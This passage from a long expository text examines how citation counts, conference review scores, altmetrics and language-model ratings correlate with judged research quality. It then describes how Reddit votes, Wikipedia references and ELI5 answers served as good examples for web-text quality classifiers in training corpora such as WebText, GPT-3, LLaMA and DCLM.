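The 2021 figures are more trustworthy. The earlier analysis counted an article once for each university that submitted it. Articles with authors at several universities tend to be better and more cited, so counting them repeatedly inflates the correlation. The earlier analysis also left out most humanities articles, which lacked the identifiers needed for matching. The correlation was weaker for articles from 2013, which had had very little time to collect citations.

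Citations can also be used to score a journal instead of an article, much as link centrality can score a host instead of a page. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) gave each of 96,031 REF articles the average citation score of its journal. Across 27 broad fields, the correlation between this score and the article's grade ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. Among narrower fields, the highest correlation was 0.54, for infectious diseases. A journal average is available the day an article appears and is only a little less accurate than the article's own citations, which take time to accumulate.

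### Limits of the REF evidence

The articles are not representative of research in general. All have authors at British universities, and each researcher submitted between one and five outputs, usually those they considered their best. About a third of the articles had four stars and half had three, so there were few poor papers to distinguish by citation count. The correlations would probably be higher across everything British academics publish, and higher still in a collection that included very poor papers.

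The newest articles had only two years to collect citations, but this seems to matter little. When the researchers kept only articles from 2014 and 2015, which had had at least five years, the correlations hardly changed. Noise in the grades also lowers all the figures here, while averaging over whole departments raises them.

### Machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, and two of the largest provide unusually good data. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) makes its reviewers' scores public even for papers it rejects. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) does not, but its 2014 organisers analysed their own records. Reviewers at both conferences score papers before the papers are cited, so citations cannot have influenced the scores.

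*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared the average review score of each ICLR 2020 submission with its citations per day since it went online. The correlation across all submissions was 0.46, similar to that of a natural science in the REF. It was much weaker among papers with similar outcomes. It was 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers, 0.17 among posters (the ordinary accepted papers), and about zero among the better papers chosen for short talks (spotlights) or long ones (orals).

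Other data on accepted papers also show a weak correlation between review scores and citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.15 between review scores and the logarithm of monthly citations for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers. For NeurIPS, the correlation was 0.09 in 2021 and 2022 and 0.10 in 2023. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 NeurIPS papers after seven years and found a correlation of 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is not significant, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

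### Range restriction

As with the lists of top universities, correlations fall when the sample includes only a narrow range of one of the two quantities, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If r is the correlation in the whole pool, and the scores in a selected group have a standard deviation u times as large as in the pool, the correlation within the group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

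provided that the selection depends only on the scores and the relation is a straight line with even scatter. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, give the acceptance rate at ICLR 2020 as 26.5%. If the conference had accepted papers strictly in order of score and chosen its spotlights and orals the same way, the formula would predict the figures in the last column.

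| ICLR 2020 | Measured correlation | Predicted from range restriction |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 0.46 | |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Posters | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Spotlights (107 papers) | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Orals (48 papers) | −0.01 | 0.17 |

The low correlation among posters is about what the narrow range alone would produce. The other two correlations are near zero but mean very little, because with so few papers the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.23 to 0.15 for spotlights and from −0.29 to 0.28 for orals. These results are poor evidence that citation counts conflict with reviewers' judgments of the best papers.

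The evidence is slightly stronger for NeurIPS 2014. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies a correlation of about 0.29 for all submissions, which would lead us to expect 0.15 among accepted papers. The measured correlation was 0.05, two standard errors lower. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. These figures give that conclusion some support but don't settle it.

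The same problem affects research on grants. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 6,873 grants for heart, lung and blood research. Reviewers' rankings barely distinguished the projects that later produced a top-10% paper from those that did not (AUC 0.52). But all of these projects had won funding, so nobody could see how the rejected proposals would have fared.

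### Visibility

In the ICLR table, only the rejected papers differ from the prediction by more than chance would explain. Their correlation is 0.22, whereas range restriction alone would leave 0.35. Tran and colleagues have a good explanation, which is that acceptance itself raises citations by putting a paper in front of thousands of researchers. Because high scores lead to acceptance, scores and citations would correlate over the whole pool even if reviewers had no insight. Rejected papers get no such help from ICLR. Estimating the correlation for the whole pool from the rejected papers alone gives about 0.30, nearly the same as for NeurIPS 2014. Even this may be slightly high, since the better rejected papers can later appear at other prominent conferences.

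Acceptance does not explain all of the link between review scores and citations, because some of it also appears among rejected papers. Wang compared ways of choosing a few extra papers to accept from 10,625 that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Ranking them by average score picked papers that later received more citations than a lottery's picks would have. Ranking them by how far one enthusiastic reviewer's score stood above the rest did about as well as a lottery. The comparison leaves out the 30% of rejected papers whose citations Wang could not verify.

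The newest figures are higher, probably partly because of how the papers were sampled. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 for ICLR 2025, with 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones. It analysed only 126 papers, chosen to include equal numbers at most score levels, whereas real submissions cluster in the middle. Judging by the paper's figures for reviewer agreement, scores varied about twice as much in the sample as in the full pool. Correcting for that with the same formula lowers 0.57 to about 0.34, before any allowance for visibility.

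The effect of a venue's visibility on citations is hard to measure because prominent venues also choose better papers. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) matches language processing papers by content and year, and finds that those at general machine learning conferences had about 75% more citations than their nearest matches at specialist ones. Differences in authorship do not seem to explain the gap, but two papers with similar content can still differ in quality. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) adds that authors who expect few citations may submit to less competitive conferences. A conference's selectivity would then correlate with its citation counts even if its reviewers chose papers at random.

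Reviewers may also miss something that others can see. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors with several submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank their own papers by quality. Among authors with more than one accepted paper, the top-ranked paper later averaged 27 citations and the bottom-ranked paper 14. Splitting the same authors' papers by review score gave averages of 26 and 18, which did not differ significantly. Either authors judge their own work better than hurried reviewers do, or they put more effort into promoting the paper they like best. Either way, flaws in citation counts do not fully explain a low correlation between review scores and citations.

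### Why authors cite

A citation count measures quality only to the extent that authors cite papers for being good, or at least useful. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, collect evidence that they often have other reasons. In studies of citing behaviour, up to half of citations were perfunctory, such as those listing earlier work in an introduction, and up to 40% served mainly to persuade the reader. In one survey covering 17,154 citations, 9,380 authors said that 54% of the works they had cited had little or no influence on them. Most studies also find that 10% to 20% of citations are wrong, either because the reference contains an error or because the cited work does not support the claim.

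Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise in citation counts from bias. Noise is random variation in which of several suitable papers an author cites. Bias consistently favors some papers over others, so it does not average out even over hundreds of citations. In medicine, for example, authors prefer to cite studies with statistically significant results, which can make an ineffective treatment seem better supported than it is. A developer who selected medical papers by citation count would bring that preference into the training data.

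Cumulative advantage also biases citation counts. Authors often copy references from other papers' reference lists, sometimes without reading the works they cite. A paper that already appears in many lists is more likely to be copied into the next one, so early luck can lead to a large difference in citations between two equally good papers. The sociologist Robert Merton called the tendency of credit to go to those who already have it the Matthew effect. This effect would explain why REF grades rise with the logarithm of citations, since a famous paper's later citations are due more to its fame and so carry less information about its quality.

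Differences in citation habits between fields remain a problem even after normalisation. Scholars in the humanities have less need to build directly on one another's results, and much of their work appears in books, which citation databases mostly leave out. Philosophers often cite a work to criticise it. In machine learning, papers on a popular topic attract citations whether they are good or bad. When Hoepner and colleagues split the accepted ICLR 2023 papers by topic, the link between citations and review scores became stronger in some topics and disappeared in others.

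Citation counts also correlate with features that have little to do with merit. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) reviews dozens of studies of such features. In one meta-analysis, article length had an average correlation of 0.31 with citations, perhaps because longer articles contain more to cite. This resembles the finding that larger websites had better ratings and more links. In computer science, papers whose titles end in a question mark had 16% more citations than other papers. The question mark may attract readers, but it probably doesn't improve the research.

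Finally, people manipulate citations because careers depend on them. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues created a profile for a fictional scientist and bought it 50 citations for $300. Buying citations is like buying links, except that each citation must come from a document that looks like a paper. Journals with real peer review make this harder, but sites that accept any upload and search engines that index everything make it easy.

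### Citations and replication

A REF grade combines originality, significance and rigour, so citation counts could agree with it because they track significance, even if they are unrelated to whether the findings are true. Replication projects test this separately by repeating published experiments with new participants and checking whether the original result appears again.

Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used three replication projects in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), covering experiments from leading psychology journals, leading economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers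 accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, and that interesting results attract citations.

The three projects attempted only 139 replications, and citation counts are so uneven that a few famous papers can shift an average. Larger studies suggest that citations and replicability are unrelated, more than that they are negatively related. Michael Dougherty and Zachary Horne examined 190 replication attempts and the statistical tests in 45,144 articles for *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality in the behavioural and brain sciences* (2022). Citations were a weak and inconsistent predictor of successful replication, correct statistical reporting and strength of evidence. For *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades* (2023), Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi trained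 a model to estimate replicability from a paper's text and applied it to more than 14,000 articles. A paper's citation count was unrelated to its estimated replicability, but papers by authors with more career citations scored somewhat higher.

A failed replication does not prove that the original result was wrong, since the second experiment may differ in some way that matters. All of this evidence also comes from the behavioural sciences, and the results might be different in chemistry and physics. But in psychology at least, a developer could not use citation counts to choose papers with reliable findings. PageRank is similarly unrelated to the accuracy of websites.

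### Online attention

Altmetrics count online attention to research, such as social media posts, news stories, blog posts and saves in the reference manager Mendeley. They build up within days, whereas citations take years. In *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?* (2023), Thelwall and colleagues compared them with REF 2021 grades for about 67,000 articles. Nearly all agreed with the grades less well than citations did. Among the altmetrics, Mendeley reader counts agreed best, probably because people who save an article are often researchers who intend to cite it. Twitter post counts correlated with the grades at 0.3 or more in eight of the 34 panels, and counts of news stories and blog posts generally had weaker correlations. As with citations, agreement was best in the health and physical sciences and worst in the arts and humanities.

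Online attention can lead to citations, so the two are not independent signals of quality. *Position* (2024) examines AI papers recommended on Twitter by two people with very large followings. Papers that either of them shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for similar papers that neither had shared. These two people may be good at spotting papers that would have been cited often anyway. But if their posts cause even part of the difference, a paper's citation count depends partly on whether one of them shared it.

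## How reviewer disagreement and averaging change the correlation

Citations agree with peer review much more closely in studies of whole departments than in studies of single papers. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, reviewed three decades of studies comparing citations with the British research assessments. Most comparisons of departments gave correlations of about 0.7, and a few reached 0.9. *The Metric Tide*, which compared single papers, reported correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. Researchers disagreed about whether 0.7 was high enough for citations to replace the peer review panels.

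### Averaging over a department

Many of the errors in citation counts cancel out over a large number of papers. A good paper that nobody noticed offsets a mediocre one that became fashionable. To see how much this helps, let a paper's citation score be its quality plus independent noise, and let the score correlate with quality at 0.3. If quality has a variance of 1, the noise must have a variance of 10.1, because 1/√(1 + 10.1) is 0.3. Suppose also that a tenth of the variation in quality lies between departments and the rest between papers in the same department. For averages of 100 papers,

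variance of average quality = 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109

variance of average noise = 10.1/100 = 0.101

correlation = √(0.109/(0.109 + 0.101)) = 0.72

Averaging cuts the variance of the noise to a hundredth but the variance of quality only to about a ninth, because the differences between departments remain. The correlation rises only because of those differences. With random groups of 100 papers, both variances would shrink by the same factor, and the group averages would still correlate at 0.3.

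Averaging also does not remove error that a department's papers share. For example, all its papers may get extra citations because the department is famous or works in a speciality with long reference lists. The table shows the correlation when the papers share some of the noise variance.

| Papers averaged | No shared noise | 1% of noise shared | 10% of noise shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
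| 10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

If 1% of the noise is common to all of a department's papers, the correlation can't rise much above 0.7, however many papers the department publishes. At 10%, the noise is as concentrated in departments as quality is, so averaging doesn't raise the correlation.

Errors can also be shared across a whole field. For each field, Traag and Waltman divided the number of papers that received four stars in REF 2014 by the number that were among the most-cited tenth of their field and year. The ratio was about 0.6 in clinical medicine, 1.2 in mathematics and 12.6 in classics. The classics ratio is so high mainly because the citation database covered only 9% of the submissions, though some panels may also have been more generous than others. Whatever the cause, ranking departments across fields by citations would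 put mathematics departments lower than the panels did, and a larger sample of papers would not correct this.

A high correlation for departments does not mean that citations are good at identifying the best individual papers. In the example without shared noise, a department's average citation score correlates at 0.72 with the department's average quality but at only 0.24 with the quality of any one of its papers. The paper's own citation score correlates slightly better with its quality, at 0.3. This fits the REF 2021 finding that a journal's average citation score predicts an article's grade slightly less well than the article's own citations do. The same reasoning applies to scores for web hosts, depending on how much of the variation in page quality is between hosts.

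The right level of comparison therefore depends on the decision. Traag and Waltman argue for comparing departments because the REF exists to assess and fund institutions. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) defends comparing single papers for the Italian assessment, where citation measures could replace peer review of an individual paper. Comparisons of single papers are also the relevant ones for a developer who keeps or discards one document at a time.

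### Totals and percentages

Some of the highest published correlations are high mainly because departments differ in size. Suppose one department submits 200 papers, of which 20% are highly cited and 30% get four stars from peer reviewers. Another submits 20 papers, of which 30% are highly cited and 20% get four stars. By percentage, the smaller department ranks higher on citations and the larger one ranks higher on peer review. But the larger department has more papers of both kinds, with 40 highly cited papers against 6 and 60 four-star papers against 4, so citations and peer review seem to agree perfectly when totals are compared.

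Traag and Waltman simulated 1,000 departments whose citation and review averages were unrelated. When they multiplied both averages by department size, the totals could correlate at 0.7 to 0.8. In real data for mathematics, the percentages of highly cited papers and four-star papers correlated at only 0.39, but the totals correlated at 0.96. A 1988 study of an earlier assessment found correlations of 0.63 in physics and 0.77 in chemistry for a department's total influence, a measure in the style of Pinski and Narin. For influence per paper, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.34. The highest correlation in Traag and Waltman's review, 0.97, came from totals for whole universities with all subjects combined.

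A correlation between totals cannot show whether citations identify good work. Totals are still the right quantity for some purposes, since a university's REF funding depends partly on how many four-star papers it has.

### How far citations would move a department's result

A correlation also gives little idea of how a department's result would change if citations replaced the panel. Traag and Waltman therefore predicted each department's share of four-star papers from its citations and compared it with the panel's figure. In physics, 1,363 submissions had four stars and 2,769 were in the most-cited tenth, so they counted each highly cited paper as 0.49 of a four-star paper. For a department with 40% of its papers in the most-cited tenth, they would predict that about 20% have four stars. The table gives the median gap between the prediction and the panel's figure, in percentage points and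 as a percentage of the panel's figure.

| Field | Correlation of percentages | Correlation of totals | Median gap, percentage points | Median gap, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Public health | 0.83 | 0.98 | 3.0 | 16% |
| Economics | 0.89 | 0.95 | 5.9 | 27% |
| Biology | 0.69 | 0.98 | 9.0 | 32% |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.96 | 5.9 | 33% |
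| Philosophy | 0.42 | 0.83 | 13.6 | 52% |

Economics has the highest correlation in the table, but its gap is about twice that of physics. Biology has the same correlation of totals as physics, yet a typical biology department's number of four-star papers would change by almost a third if citations replaced peer review. For individual departments, the two measures can differ by much more than the median. In physics, Oxford would have 22% fewer four-star papers by citations than by peer review, and Aberystwyth would have about three and a half times as many.

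Whether a gap of 12% is large depends on how much a second panel would differ from the first. No data existed on this for the REF, so Traag and Waltman simulated a second panel. In their model, every paper has a true value, reviewers see that value multiplied by a random error, and the paper gets four stars if the result passes a threshold. They ran it with both small and large errors. In physics, citations agreed with the real panel about as well as the simulated panel did. In clinical medicine and public health, citations came fairly close, although the relative gaps were larger than a second panel would be expected to produce. Traag and Waltman conclude that in these three fields, citations agree with peer review about as well as peer review agrees with itself.

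That conclusion rests on an assumed amount of reviewer error, and some panels had citation data, as in 2021. The fields with the best agreement also tend to have large departments, which gave reviewers' errors more chance to cancel out. Departments averaged 432 submissions in clinical medicine and 157 in physics, compared with 54 in philosophy. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because agreement was poor in mathematics even though its departments averaged 132 submissions.

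### Reliability and the correction for it

Reviewer error also lowers the correlation for single papers, and statisticians have a standard correction for it. Reliability is the share of variation in a measurement that would recur if someone repeated the measurement independently. If two reviewers score the same papers independently and each score is quality plus noise of the same size, their scores correlate at exactly the reliability of one reviewer. Noise widens the spread of the scores without adding to what they have in common with anything else, so

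observed r = true r × √(reliability of the signal × reliability of the judgement)

Suppose that citations and reviews correlate at 0.3, and that the reliability is 0.4 for the reviews and 0.9 for the citation scores. To correct for unreliability, we divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The square root of 0.4 × 0.9 is 0.6, so the underlying correlation in this example is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, considerably stronger than the observed 0.3.

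Reviewer noise also helps explain why the correlation is lower for single papers than for departments. In the earlier example, citations correlated at 0.3 with quality itself. If quality is measured by a review with a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation for single papers falls to 0.19. For averages of 100 papers it falls only from 0.72 to 0.68, because averaging removes most of the reviewers' noise too. The resulting correlations, 0.19 and 0.68, are close to the two that had seemed to contradict each other.

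A reviewer reliability of about 0.4 to 0.5 is realistic, at least in machine learning. In 2014, NeurIPS sent 166 papers through two separate committees. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 of them, but only 22 papers were on both lists, so rerunning the review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021.

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to separate the part of a score that all of a paper's reviewers shared from the part specific to one reviewer. After they adjusted for some reviewers being harsher than others, the two parts had almost equal variance (1.28 and 1.27), which gives a single reviewer a reliability of 0.50. Without that adjustment, the reliability would be 0.46.

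The average of several reviewers' scores should be more reliable than a single reviewer's score. Averaging three scores cuts the variance of the noise to a third, so the reliability should be 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75. But the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with their figure of 0.50, but that figure is for the correlation between two individual reviewers. The correlation may have been lower than expected because reviewers on the same committee discussed the paper and influenced one another. They would then have shared some errors, which averaging would not remove.

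Reliability also depends on how much the papers vary in quality. If the submissions had varied half as much and the reviewers had been just as noisy, a single reviewer's reliability would have dropped from 0.50 to about 0.34. REF submissions are mostly their authors' best work, so they could vary less in quality and their grades could be less reliable than conference scores, although the REF's pairs of experts and panel discussions should help.

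### Two reviewers per paper in Italy

Italy's national assessment provides a direct comparison between citations and a second reviewer. Its organisers sent a random tenth of the submissions in science, engineering, medicine and economics to two independent reviewers, who each gave a total score between 3 and 30. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, analysed 4,560 of these papers from 78 universities. They compared citations and the second reviewer's scores separately with the first reviewer's scores. Comparing citations with the average of the two reviewers' scores would have favoured citations, because the average is less noisy than a single reviewer's score.

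For single papers, the typical difference from the first reviewer's score was about 3 points, whether the comparison was with citations, journal measures or the second reviewer. This suggests that neither citations nor a second reviewer predicts a reviewer's score very precisely, but it does not establish that the two are equally good, because the typical difference barely changes with the quality of the predictor. If scores are normally distributed, a predictor that correlates with them at 0.3 reduces the typical error by only 5% compared with guessing the average for every paper, and one that correlates at 0.5 reduces it by 13%.

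The differences were smaller for whole universities, and citations again did about as well as the second reviewer in most fields. The clearest exception was physics, where the two sets of reviewers typically differed by 1.0 point on a university's average, while citations and reviewers differed by 1.9. Traag and Waltman's simulation had been most favourable to citations in that same field. The countries and measures differ, so the Italian result doesn't refute the British one, but it comes from real second reviews. With several reviewers per paper, the comparison would probably be less favourable to citations in other fields as well.

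### What the correction cannot show

The corrected correlation describes agreement with the average opinion of a very large number of similar reviewers, and that average can be wrong if reviewers make the same mistakes. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that choose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Traag and colleagues note that reviewers may favour institutions with strong reputations. If famous institutions also attract extra citations, averaging over departments raises the correlation between citations and reviews without making either a better measure of quality.

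The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Reviewers who look up a paper's citations or trust its journal give scores that share some errors with the citation count. This makes the observed correlation too high, and dividing by a number below 1 raises it further. The result also depends on the assumed reliability. In the example, reviewer reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 would give corrected correlations of 0.58 and 0.41. If the reliabilities of both measurements are low enough, the formula can give a correlation above 1, which is impossible.

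It makes sense for a developer to correct the correlation for noise in the reviews but not for noise in the citation counts, because a filter that sorts papers by citations has to use the noisy counts. With a reviewer reliability of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.47. If citation score and quality are jointly normal, the better of two papers has the higher score 66% of the time, rather than the 60% implied by the uncorrected correlation. Correcting for noise in the citations as well would raise the correlation to 0.5, but that figure would apply only to a citation score without noise.

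### Language models as scorers

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a language model can estimate a paper's quality better than citations can. They usually give the model the REF's instructions for assessors, along with the paper's title and abstract, and ask for a score from one to four stars. The largest comparison with citations is Thelwall (2026), *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, which scored 107,212 REF 2021 articles five times with each of three OpenAI models and averaged the results. ChatGPT-4o's scores correlated positively with expert grades in 33 of 34 fields. Their correlation was stronger than that of long-term citation rates in 21 fields and short-term rates in 26. The main exception was physics, where citations did better. A newer model, ChatGPT-5 mini, had stronger correlations overall.

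Averaging raises correlations for model scores, as it does for citations. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.285 for ChatGPT-4o when each article has its own score. When the 2026 study also averaged the model's scores by department, correlations for ChatGPT-5 mini reached 0.905 and were higher than those for citations in 31 of the 34 fields. The models differ, and 0.905 is the highest correlation for any field rather than an average, but averaging by department probably explains much of the difference.

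Asking a model the same question several times and averaging its scores removes some of the noise. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles for Research*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) found that the average of five scores did better than a single score in all 16 of their tests. Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, though. Google's Gemma 3 gave the same score all five times for 95.7% of the articles in that study, but its average correlation with the grades was only 0.239.

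### Department averages in place of article scores

In most of these studies, an article's "expert grade" is actually the average grade of the department that submitted it, because the REF's article scores no longer exist. Studies as recent as *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) use these averages. If a tenth of the variation in grades lies between departments, even a model that gave every article its exact REF grade would correlate with the averages at only √0.1, or 0.32. Correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 may therefore reflect much better predictions than they seem to.

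This substitution lowers the correlations of citations and model scores by the same factor, so comparisons between them remain fair as long as neither favours particular departments for reasons other than quality. A model could easily do so, for example by preferring a type of research in which one department specialises (*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?*, 2026). An early test, *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024), estimated the highest correlation that a perfect scorer could reach in each field. ChatGPT-4o mini came implausibly close to this limit in many fields and passed it in three, though by no more than chance could explain. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that strong departments may have been better at presenting their work in abstracts. Their correlations, from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology,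 are not comparable with later ones because the study sampled only the highest- and lowest-scoring departments.

Direct expert ratings are available only for small samples. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, obtained confidential internal ratings of 58 articles from one information science department. Scores from three models correlated moderately with the ratings, and the models did about as well with titles and abstracts as with full texts. The researchers conclude that the models guess quality rather than evaluate it. One review listed too little detail about a study's sample and methods as a weakness, although the full paper contained those details. The models also seldom gave low scores, perhaps because authors present their own work favourably and the scores reflect that presentation.

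Writing style seems to affect these guesses. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) measured the reading difficulty of 99,277 abstracts by word and sentence length. Harder abstracts had significantly higher model scores in 23 of 34 fields, but significantly higher department grades in only nine. Averaging grades by department weakens correlations, so this comparison exaggerates the contrast. But the contrast also appeared in six health and life science fields where Thelwall had scored 500 articles per field himself. In clinical medicine, reading difficulty correlated with the model's scores at 0.33 and with Thelwall's at 0.12. These correlations do not prove that difficult prose causes the higher scores, and Thelwall is not a specialist in these fields. In several of the science and medical fields, harder abstracts usually had slightly fewer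 citations. Making an abstract harder to read takes an author a few minutes and is much easier than obtaining citations.

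## Reddit votes, Wikipedia references and GitHub stars as starting points for filters

A quality classifier rates a web page only by its text. Developers need examples of good text to train it, and many have used pages that people had voted for or linked to. Popularity then affects how the whole corpus is filtered, including billions of pages that nobody voted on.

### From votes to a score

Suppose a developer collects the pages that Reddit users recommended and labels them good, then labels a random sample of a web crawl bad. A classifier learns which words are more common in the good pages. It gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps mostly high-scoring pages.

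Each step loses information. People vote for many reasons, and the count doesn't record which. A joke, an infuriating news story and a clear explanation of the tides can all receive 50 votes, while a page that nobody posted receives none. The developer then applies a cut-off, which discards most of the remaining information by treating a page that barely passes and a page with thirty thousand votes as equally good examples.

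In training, the classifier learns anything that distinguishes the good examples from the random sample, whether or not it relates to merit. If Reddit users share a lot of political news, the names of politicians will raise a page's score. Most of these classifiers only count words or short runs of words, so they can't follow an argument or check a fact. A false story written like a newspaper article will therefore score much like a true one. The classifier also scores each new page without using anyone's opinion of that page.

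Training a classifier on these examples also has two advantages. Chance differences in individual votes largely average out over hundreds of thousands of examples, although the voters' shared tastes remain, and the classifier applies them to the rest of the web. Buying votes for one page also hardly changes such a large set of examples, but anyone who can imitate their style can get a page past the classifier without votes.

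### WebText and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2, announced in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that Common Crawl contained too much unintelligible text and that filtering it by hand would have been too expensive. They instead collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score of upvotes minus downvotes. Reddit gives every new post one point, so a post needed at least two net upvotes from other people. The researchers took this score as a sign that users had found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny". The 45 million links, none later than December 2017, yielded slightly over 8 million documents after deduplication and some cleaning. The researchers excluded Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

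OpenWebText2 is a public re-creation of WebText, and its *WebText Background* credits Reddit with "decentralized curation by design". The Reddit users who do this curating tend to be younger and more often male than the general public. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. They also found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText, an earlier re-creation, supplied 75% of its documents. The largest suppliers were British and American news organisations, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*.

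WebText became a set of examples with GPT-3, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from unfiltered Common Crawl. It then kept or dropped each page partly at random. For a page with score s, a computer drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − s. With the version of the distribution that OpenAI used,

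chance of keeping the page = 1/(2 − s)^α

where α sets how strict the filter is. OpenAI chose α = 9 to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText itself. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open corpus, reports the same rule with α = 3 and with OpenWebText2 as the only good examples.

| Classifier score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
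| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 13% |

The Pile's developers kept 24% of their Common Crawl pages in this way, and would have kept 6% with α = 9. The random element lets in some pages unlike any of the examples, which matters because a page with a low score can be a poem or a recipe as well as junk. OpenAI reports that the filter improved the model's predictions on several other kinds of text.

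A stricter filter can produce a worse model. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) started from *The Pile*'s rule and tested six values of α between 1 and 8. Every training set was 40 GB, so stricter filters required more raw crawl. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at downstream tasks. One likely reason is that a very strict filter selects the pages most like a popular Reddit link, which are not necessarily the best pages.

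### Pages that Wikipedia cites

For LLaMA in 2023, Meta used a classifier with a different set of good examples, the pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier as one of ten filters in *AboutMe* (2024). LLaMA's developers used it to make a yes-or-no decision about each page. The developers of RedPajama, an open re-creation of LLaMA's training data, kept pages that scored at least 0.25. Neither method involved chance, so a page unlike the examples was dropped.

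A Wikipedia editor who adds a reference has normally looked at the page and wants it to support a statement. That is a better reason to choose a page than finding it funny, as a Reddit voter might. The method resembles TrustRank with Wikipedia as the only trusted site and trust passing only to the pages it links to directly. But the classifier then extends that trust to any page with similar wording, which a spammer can imitate. Editors also cite a page for one fact at a time, so a model may learn little from an excellent reference, such as an official table of election results.

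### The DCLM classifier

Reddit votes affect recent open corpora mainly through the classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing ways of selecting training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained the classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages that had already passed hand-written rules. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. The rest came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

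Li and colleagues used votes to choose the ELI5 examples, which made up half of their good examples. They took questions with a score of at least 0 and at least three comments, and paired each question with its highest-scoring answer if that answer scored at least 5. If answers tied, they took the longest.

To compare these examples with the older choices, they trained models with 7 billion parameters on the tenth of pages that each classifier ranked highest. The Core score in the table averages 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The row without a classifier comes from a separate experiment by Li and colleagues with the same training settings.

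| Good examples | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

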